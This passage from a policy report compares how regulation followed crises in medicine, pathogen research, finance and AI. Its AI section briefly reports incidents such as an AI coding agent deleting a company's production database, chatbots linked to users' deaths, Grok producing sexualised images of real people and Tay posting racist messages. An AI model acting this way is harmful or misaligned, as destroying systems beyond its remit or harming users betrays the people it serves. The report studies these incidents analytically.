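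Investigators then found problems that the Gelsinger family had not known about. Monkeys had died after much higher doses of related viruses, a fact included in an early version of the consent form but missing from the one Gelsinger signed. The FDA found that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped the trial and told the agency. It also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was over the trial's limit when they treated him. James Wilson, the head of the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with rights to the institute's discoveries, and the consent form referred to this financial interest only in general terms.

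The failure to report went far beyond one university. NIH asked everyone running trials with the same type of virus to send in whatever they had left out. The total came to 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 (less than 6%) to NIH promptly, as its guidelines required. The total overstates the danger, because many of these patients were already gravely ill and their illness could explain what happened to them. Some researchers had told the FDA, which kept such reports confidential, and thought that was enough. But NIH collected reports to sort the harmless events from the warnings, and it could not do that with only 39.

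Gene therapy researchers had been required to send reports to NIH for years, but before 1999 nobody checked whether they did. Unlike pilots who send reports to NASA, they got nothing for reporting, and a report could become public and alarm investors or future volunteers.

In January 2000 the FDA halted all of the institute's human gene therapy trials, and the university later stopped the institute from running any more. The family sued and settled within weeks for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university and a Washington children's hospital that had taken part together paid the government just over $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson accepted a ban on leading human trials until 2010.

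The government's main institutional response was to open the Office for Human Research Protections in the health department in June 2000. It replaced an office inside NIH, a move that an NIH panel had recommended three months before Gelsinger died. The FDA and NIH also tightened the monitoring of gene therapy trials.

The NIH committee gained some importance from the scandal but did not get its veto back. As gene therapy gradually became more ordinary, officials came to see a second federal review as duplication. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, which the FDA still reviews, and the separate requirement to report adverse events to NIH. It also renamed the committee and gave it a broader role advising on emerging technologies.

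### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details of the work, but changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers were published in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. The US government issued its first oversight policy for this kind of research in March 2012.

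In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have accidentally exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill, but that October the Obama administration paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, on influenza, SARS and MERS. The first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review framework in 2017, and the second ordered a stricter policy in May 2025 but missed its own deadline for writing it (Reason, 2025).

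Supporters of the 2025 order relied heavily on the suspicion that Covid-19 began in a laboratory. The new policy appeared on 28 July 2026. Bhattacharya's statement that day, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans federal support for such work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that it applies to experiments based on their possible consequences, instead of whether the pathogen is on a short list.

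That makes the policy harder to evade but also to interpret. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules find the wording vague. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training, because a ban could stop research that helps to detect and treat disease. The prohibition does not cover privately funded work, which a working group is due to consider.

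NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up an independent review body and 120 days, until 25 November, to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as possibly dangerous stay paused until both exist. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December.

NIH is replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend their scope from genetic engineering to most laboratory research on biological hazards, and cover privately funded projects at any institution that takes NIH money. The comment period closed on 19 October.

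### Which regimes lasted

| Regime | What came before it | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of vaccines and serums, 1902 | Deaths | Statute | Running, now at the FDA |
| Safety review of new drugs, 1938 | Deaths | Statute | Running, stronger since 1962 |
| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Near miss at home, disaster abroad | Statute | Running |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | No incident | Condition of funding | Running, replacement in draft |
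| NIH committee's review of gene therapy trials, 1980s | No deaths | Condition of funding | Ended in 2019 |
| Pathogen research policies, from 2012 | Alarming papers, then laboratory lapses | Executive policy | Replaced several times |

All three regimes that Congress put into law have survived. In this small group, having a statute matters more than whether an incident came first, since the pathogen policies followed well-publicised scares and have been the least stable. Presidents and agencies wrote those policies on their own authority, so their successors could rewrite them. The NIH guidelines are the exception. They have lasted fifty years without a statute of their own, probably because universities can't afford to lose the funding and already have biosafety committees with staff and routines.

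A statute protects an agency's powers better than its ability to use them. The FDA still has every major authority it gained in 1938 and 1962, but according to the Asterisk review, it has recently lost about 15% of its employees, including many of its most experienced leaders.

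## Case histories from financial crises

American drug law has mostly become stricter since 1902, whereas governments tighten financial regulation after a crash and often loosen it once markets are calm. Financial regulation is therefore useful for studying how long crisis laws stay strict. The first response to a crisis has taken anywhere from weeks to more than six years.

### The panic of 1907

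In October 1907 depositors ran on New York's trust companies, poorly regulated firms that did much the same business as banks. The United States had no central bank to lend to them, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised a private rescue. According to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*, Congress recognised that it could not keep relying on wealthy individuals. In May 1908 it allowed banks to issue emergency currency and set up a National Monetary Commission to study reform. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this response "feeble".

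The commission, under Senator Nelson Aldrich, published more than thirty volumes of research and proposed a central reserve association run by bankers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic* explains that politicians agreed on the problems but not on a solution, and that Aldrich's name helped doom the plan because the South and West saw him as a spokesman for eastern wealth. In 1912 a House inquiry into the "money trust" turned opinion further against the bankers, and Woodrow Wilson, whose party had opposed the Aldrich plan, won the presidency. His party then borrowed much of the plan's technical content but put a government board in charge of a network of regional banks. Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913.

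*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven financial laws, ranks the Panic of 1907 as the least important of three events behind the Federal Reserve Act, after the Pujo inquiry and the 1912 election. *Origins of the Federal Reserve System*, a Cleveland Fed paper, calls the panic the proximate factor. They can both be partly right. The panic put a central bank back on the agenda and led to the research, and the events of 1912 decided who would control the bank.

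### The crash of 1929

Congress passed no securities law for more than three years after the stock market crash of October 1929. The Senate Banking Committee began an investigation in 1932, but it attracted little notice until the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as chief counsel in January 1933. Pecora got Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, to admit that he had avoided income tax by selling shares to his wife at a loss. Mitchell resigned within days. Banks were failing across the country at the time, and Franklin Roosevelt was about to take office.

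The crash was already common knowledge when Pecora explained what had gone wrong, much as the Food and Drug Administration later did for the elixir deaths of 1937. He concluded that bankers had misled the public and that the law had let them. The Securities Act of May 1933 made companies disclose their finances when they sold shares. The Banking Act of 1933, often called Glass-Steagall, introduced federal deposit insurance and separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. In June 1934 another law created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Pecora became one of its first commissioners.

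### Herstatt, 1974

On 26 June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. It was afternoon in Cologne but still morning in New York. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks never received the dollars they were due in return. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the leading industrial countries had set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

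The governors could move quickly because they needed nothing from any legislature. They already met regularly in Basel, and they gave the committee a secretariat but no legal powers. Its standards are not binding until national authorities adopt them. In this respect the committee resembles the nuclear industry's INPO. The specific danger that Herstatt exposed remained after this quick response, and large banks did not open a dedicated system for settling both sides of a currency trade together until 2002.

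The committee's second set of standards took longer. Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that negotiations ran from 1998 to 2004, with no crisis to hurry them. She argues that the experts still got the standards badly wrong despite the extra time. Their rules treated mortgages and government bonds as safe, which encouraged banks all over the world to hold the same assets, and many of those assets collapsed together in 2008.

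### Enron, then WorldCom

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that did not appear in its accounts. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter one that would take oversight of auditors away from the accounting profession, which lobbied hard against it. His bill got through committee on 18 June, but its prospects were uncertain. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

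After Enron, opponents of the bill could say that one company had behaved dishonestly and that prosecutors could deal with it. WorldCom was in a different industry and its fraud was much cruder, but it had the same auditor, Arthur Andersen. A second case made auditing in general look at fault. The timing of WorldCom's confession probably mattered as much as what it revealed. When WorldCom confessed, share prices were falling, congressional elections were four months away, and a detailed bill that had not existed in January was waiting for a vote.

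The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from the work. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for it.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and Silicon Valley Bank

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. It also created a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Its Volcker rule restricted banks' trading on their own account, and other provisions put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, including regular stress tests.

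Much of the Act directed agencies to write rules later. Romano counts 848 pages, compared with 31 in the Federal Reserve Act, and says it required 400 rules and 87 studies. Agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) describes bankers' incentive pay as the most extreme failure, because regulators drafted elaborate rules on it and never adopted any.

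In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for closer supervision of banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked the Senate in 2015 for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

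In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had seen the problems but acted too slowly. It also found that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law, and a softer attitude among supervisors, had contributed. Defenders of the law reply that it let the Federal Reserve keep strict rules for any bank with more than $100 billion in assets, so the loosening was the regulator's choice. They add that the official stress tests at the time mostly used scenarios with falling interest rates, and would probably have missed the danger from rising rates.

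The rollback probably made Silicon Valley Bank's failure more likely, but it was not enough on its own to cause it. The older rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, though hardly enough to cover a run of that size. Coffee had written in 2018 that an asset threshold of $50 billion was probably too low and that $250 billion might be too high, and Silicon Valley Bank's assets were between those two figures.

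The response in 2023 was also weaker than after earlier crises. Regulators guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, which calmed the public, and Congress passed no major banking law in the next two years. In July 2023, regulators proposed higher capital requirements. Banks campaigned against them, and the proposal was still unfinished when the administration changed in January 2025.

### Two authorities under attack

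Congress designed the CFPB to resist this kind of pressure. The Federal Reserve funds it, so opponents cannot cut its money in the annual budget, and at first the President could remove its director only for cause. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection, partly because it had little historical precedent. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* notes that the Court has objected to the PCAOB's design on similar grounds, but argues that nearly every major financial law has created something new. The novelty of an authority created after a crisis may make it easier to challenge in court.

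The second Trump administration tried to cut up to 90% of the CFPB's staff. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let it carry out a smaller cut immediately and sent the case back to a lower court. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) puts the smaller cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts it at around half of the remaining staff.

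The CFPB's acting director had also tried to stop drawing money from the Federal Reserve, a policy that almost closed the agency in 2025, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. State attorneys general sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ruled against the policy (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had ruled similarly (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The statute has kept the CFPB open, but enforcing it took several lawsuits, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the agency can draw by nearly half.

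Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. In May the House voted to fold it into the SEC as part of a budget bill, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The SEC, which appoints the board, then forced out the board's chair and approved a smaller budget for 2026.

### Romano against Coffee

Romano calls her theory the iron law of financial regulation. She argues that legislators facing re-election must be seen to act during a crisis, before anyone understands its causes. They adopt proposals that advocates have already prepared, often for some other problem. The resulting laws are bound to contain mistakes, and the American system makes any law hard to repeal. An example is Sarbanes-Oxley's rule on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Congress copied it from a 1991 law on banks, applied it to public companies of every size, and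 took eight years to exempt the smallest.

Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which a crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. A panel of independent experts would first judge the law by criteria written into the law itself. If the congressional committees did nothing, the panel's recommendation would still go to a vote.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, thinks that a sunset would throw away reforms that can pass only in a crisis. Investors are numerous and scattered, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so the industry normally wins. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors. When the anger fades, regulators water down the rules, enforcement weakens and Congress starts to repeal the reforms. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve", and thinks that lobbying corrects the real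 mistakes in crisis laws quickly enough without a sunset.

Romano answers Coffee that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby year-round, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also sees a contradiction in his trusting agencies to repair a law while accusing them of gutting it for the industry. The contradiction is less serious than she suggests, because the same lobbying can remove both bad rules and good ones. But Coffee then needs a way to tell good rules from bad, and he admits that finding the right level of regulation is never easy.

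| Crisis | Main result | Time taken | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1907 | Federal Reserve | 6 years 2 months | Became permanent and gained powers |
| Crash of 1929 | SEC | 4 years 7 months | Still running, some rules looser since the 1980s |
| Herstatt, 1974 | Basel Committee | About 6 months | Still running, without legal powers |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | PCAOB | 8 months from Enron, 5 weeks from WorldCom | Survived an attempt at abolition in 2025 |
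| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | CFPB and stricter bank rules | 22 months | CFPB under attack, bank rules loosened in 2018 |

Romano's account of haste fits Sarbanes-Oxley best and the Federal Reserve Act worst. Congress responded to the panic of 1907 with a temporary measure and a long expert study, which is close to what she recommends. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* also disputes the idea that Congress adopts ready-made proposals, because proposals usually change a great deal as they move through Congress.

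Counts of laws support either side less strongly than the case histories do. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, took 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 and classed ten as crisis-driven, meaning that Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years afterwards. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed about 0.48 important laws a year in them (10 in 21) and 0.24 a year otherwise (15 in 63). The rate was about twice as high around crises, but most of the laws came at other times. The method counts any important law passed in those periods as crisis-driven, whatever its subject.

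*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) measured a law's importance differently, by how often later sources cite it. The link between crises and important laws was strong for securities laws and much weaker for banking laws. So Coffee's claim that reformers get only one chance looks better supported for the SEC and Sarbanes-Oxley than for bank regulation.

Romano found that crisis laws contain more regulation and lead to more of it afterwards, though one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that such laws often pass without a hearing and under rules that limit amendments. This is good evidence of haste, but it does not show that the laws are bad. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on Sarbanes-Oxley, concludes that nobody has measured the Act's full effects well enough to settle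 whether it was worth the cost.

Coffee is stronger on what happened after 2010. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank within eight years, while the main laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century with little change. He suggests that the earlier crash had more vivid villains, and that limits on lending are unpopular with almost everyone. He also notes that Europe, where no single party can take control, was slower to pass reforms after 2008 and slower to undo them. His curve fits some other cases badly. The Federal Reserve has gained powers since 1913, and his oldest example, the Bubble Act of 1720, is a mistake because Parliament passed it with the South Sea Company's support, a few months before the company's shares collapsed.

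Industry does not always want rules repealed. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said in 2015 that regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" against new competitors. The 2018 rollback mainly helped mid-sized banks and left the largest under most of the strict rules, as one would expect if the largest had adapted to them.

The record of sunset clauses is mixed. Romano points out that 35 American states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s, and that the few studies of them were broadly positive, although no major agency closed. The Federal Reserve banks began with twenty-year charters, which Congress made permanent in 1927. If Congress had waited, the charters would have come up for renewal during the Depression, after thousands of bank failures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Romano cites as an example of a sunset clause that works,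 passed its renewal date in 2013, and Congress kept funding it for years without the review.

A six-year sunset would have put Dodd-Frank up for renewal in July 2016, when Republicans who had opposed it controlled both houses. They could have ended the law by voting against renewal, without having to pass a repeal that President Obama could veto. Romano's proposal gives a large advantage to whoever prefers no law, though she would say that elected representatives are entitled to let a law lapse.

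Romano and Coffee disagree partly because they measure different things. Romano counts statutes and rules, which do ratchet upward, while Coffee looks at how strict they are and how well they are enforced. A country can add pages of financial law every decade while its supervision weakens.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and quickly recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the CFTC traced the fall largely to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures for an investment fund. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' automated systems bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Some well-known shares briefly traded for a penny. Some analysts think the agencies put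 too much weight on one seller. A British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day with orders he meant to cancel.

Within five weeks the SEC approved automatic pauses in trading for large companies' shares. Later that year it banned the placeholder prices that had produced the one-cent trades, and in 2012 it ordered a single record of all orders so that investigators would not have to piece one together again. Congress created no new agency for automated trading, even though the Senate was debating Dodd-Frank in the month those trades occurred. The SEC already had the power to fix the fault. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades, so few people outside the industry had a lasting grievance.

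Later failures of this kind have been harder for outsiders to study. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched the main public databases of AI incidents in December 2024 and found that they left out several algorithmic trading failures known from the news or regulators' websites. Financial firms usually report such failures to regulators in confidence. Gupta and colleagues propose a shared database that regulators would fill in, with the times of trades removed. They warn that early disclosure could start a panic, citing the Flash Crash as an example, but sell orders set off the 2010 fall, and no firm had disclosed anything.

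## Earlier AI controversies and the rules that followed

Public databases of AI incidents miss many trading failures, but they are still the largest record of AI systems going wrong. They could be used to count how many incidents led to new rules and how many did not, a count that is missing for older technologies. But they record a good deal about who reacts to an incident and much less about any resulting change in the law.

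### What the AI Incident Database records

The researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, modeling it on aviation's accident records. It collects news reports and groups those about the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Editors record allegations without ruling on them. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors record a danger that has not yet hurt anyone as an "issue". Most jailbreaks would therefore not appear as incidents unless someone used them to do harm.

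Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That 55% rise depends partly on how hard the editors look. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes 109 records that editors added between February and April 2026. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for events the database had missed, and some of the new records concern fake medical advertisements from 2024. The largest group, with 22 records, was scams using faked images or voices. Nine records concerned chatbots and included several deaths. Seven concerned AI agents or coding tools, such as one that deleted a company's production database.

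News reports also say little about causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about what went wrong and how badly is unavoidable.

### Who responds to an incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a March 2025 copy of the database, with 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports. They sorted every incident by the kind of people it harmed and by whether anyone knew who had built the system (the developer) and who was running it (the deployer). They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a "response".

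Under the database's definition, a response was an official public statement from an organisation behind the system. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. The rest quoted companies answering journalists, or described what parents, police and legislators had done. The five official statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned.

Incidents drew responses more often when nobody knew who had built or run the system than when one known organisation had done both. Cases with one known organisation in both roles made up about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Cases with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. These shares imply response rates of about 4% and 15% respectively. Most of the second group were deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.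 Richards and colleagues suggest that victims with nobody to sue turned to schools, the press and politicians. Timing may explain some of the difference, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common.

In 2023, fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Although the police never recovered any images, a 14-year-old student and her mother campaigned in Washington, D.C., state officials promised a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025. A month later a different federal bill, the Take It Down Act, became law. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid complaint, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

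*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract and classify the reactions in one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three databases. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, depending on the database. This category includes lawsuits, arrests and investigations as well as new rules, so these figures overstate how often regulation followed. The model found no reaction in 2,803 entries, so legal or regulatory action appeared in less than a third of all entries.

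Journalists report lawsuits more readily than repairs, which inflates the share of legal responses. But the article used for each incident was usually the first one linked to it, so it could not mention a law passed two years later, which lowers that share. The databases also cover English-language news best and over-represent surprising events. For these reasons, nobody can use them to calculate the chance that an AI incident leads to a rule. Following single cases for several years is slower but more informative.

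### From Tempe to a reporting order

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and had turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

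The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as air crashes, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board also criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to have experts review each application for a testing permit. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to check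 each one. NHTSA did not adopt the proposal. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) notes that filing an assessment was still voluntary when Uber updated its own in August 2020.

Meanwhile, ordinary drivers were crashing while using driver assistance systems, which steer and brake but require the driver to keep watching the road. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and the car's owner died in the crash. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes in the database, several into parked emergency vehicles.

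In June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered makers and operators of driver-assistance and automated driving systems to report crashes, the serious ones within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The order required no new law from Congress because NHTSA already had the authority to demand reports from companies.

 

CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) reports that the agency issued the order to collect the information it needed to keep people safe on the road. The order did less than the NTSB had asked for, since it requires companies to report crashes afterward but not to get approval before testing. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still sets penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million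 for a related series of violations.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls speculation that NHTSA would repeal the order when the administration changed in 2025. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it, and companies now have five days to report a serious crash. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed. This is a small example of Higgs's ratchet, in which a new power shrinks but does not disappear.

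The order has a legal basis, and NHTSA has the staff and powers to enforce it, but it expires in April 2028 unless renewed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) mentions a plan to make it a permanent rule. In the same notice, the agency declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Rules on how driverless cars must behave have taken even longer. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the administration was working on some in July 2026, more than eight years after the crash in Tempe.

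### What Cruise lost, and why

The order also let NHTSA punish a company for an incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

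Senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had tried to play the full video but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

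On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped running driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

| Consequence | Size | Crash or concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8–12 million, according to press reports | Mainly the crash |
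| Software recall | 950 cars | Crash |
| California utilities regulator's penalty | $112,500 | Concealment |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | Concealment |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | Concealment |
| Loss of driverless permits | Never restored | Both |
| End of the taxi business, December 2024 | GM had spent over $10 billion | Neither alone |

The three penalties for concealment total about $2.1 million, less than the reported settlement. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. The DMV learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence about it at about the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed to its decision.

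A crash in August 2023 offers a rough comparison. A Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise kept operating. The October crash was worse and exposed a dangerous fault, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been frank. But frankness would have let Cruise propose a repair and ask for the permits back without first having to regain officials' trust. Uber, whose car had killed someone, was testing on public roads again within nine months, though with human operators aboard.

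GM blamed the closure on the cost of expanding and on growing competition. A year without driverless service in California probably made both problems worse, but GM might have closed an expensive business anyway.

### Six other controversies

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within a day. Microsoft withdrew it and published a blog post. No existing regulation applied, and none followed. Tay had offended many people but had done no lasting harm to anyone in particular, so legislators had little to fix.

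In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined some of them. One of its tools was a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two years later, the Dutch data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with an initial budget of about €1 million. The department relies mostly on powers that the data protection authority already had.

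Italy responded to a ChatGPT data breach in March 2023 without needing a new law or agency. The breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details, and Popchanovska and colleagues trace what followed. Within days, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, fixed several of the problems and resumed service that spring, while maintaining that it had complied with the law. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

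In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a faked voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered voices made with AI. It had already opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023. The FCC could rule quickly because it was interpreting an existing law, but the ruling was limited to what that law covered, which did not include deepfakes on social media.

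No regulator had such clear authority over companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. The company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and other safety staff. Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old in California. By then, the state's legislature was considering SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January.

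California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. That office cannot punish operators, but people harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

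Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of women and some children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations under existing laws, and X restricted the feature. As Kingdon would predict, Britain also had a measure ready before the scandal. Parliament had passed an offence of creating such images in 2025, and the government then brought it into force.

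### Why some of them led to rules

The table compares these cases on three conditions that might explain the difference. "Ready measure" means that a bill, or a formal proposal for the same remedy, existed before the incident.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Regulator with jurisdiction | Ready measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | No | No | No | None |
| Tempe and Tesla crashes | Yes | Yes | No | Reporting order after 39 months |
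| Dutch benefits | Yes | Partly | No | New department after two years |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Partly | Yes | Not needed | Suspension within days |
| Biden robocall | Few | Yes | Inquiry open | Ruling after 18 days |
| Westfield deepfakes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but another bill passed | State and federal laws after about 18 months |
| Chatbot suicides | Yes | Not clearly | No | State law a year after the first lawsuit |
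| Grok images | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Britain | Investigations and an offence in force within weeks |

The speed of a response seems to depend most on whether a regulator already has jurisdiction. Italy's authority, the FCC and the regulators investigating Grok could all act without waiting for a legislature. But jurisdiction did not guarantee speed, since NHTSA had the power to order crash reports in 2018 and waited until 2021. Jurisdiction also tends to limit what follows, because an official who can already issue an order has no need to ask for a new authority.

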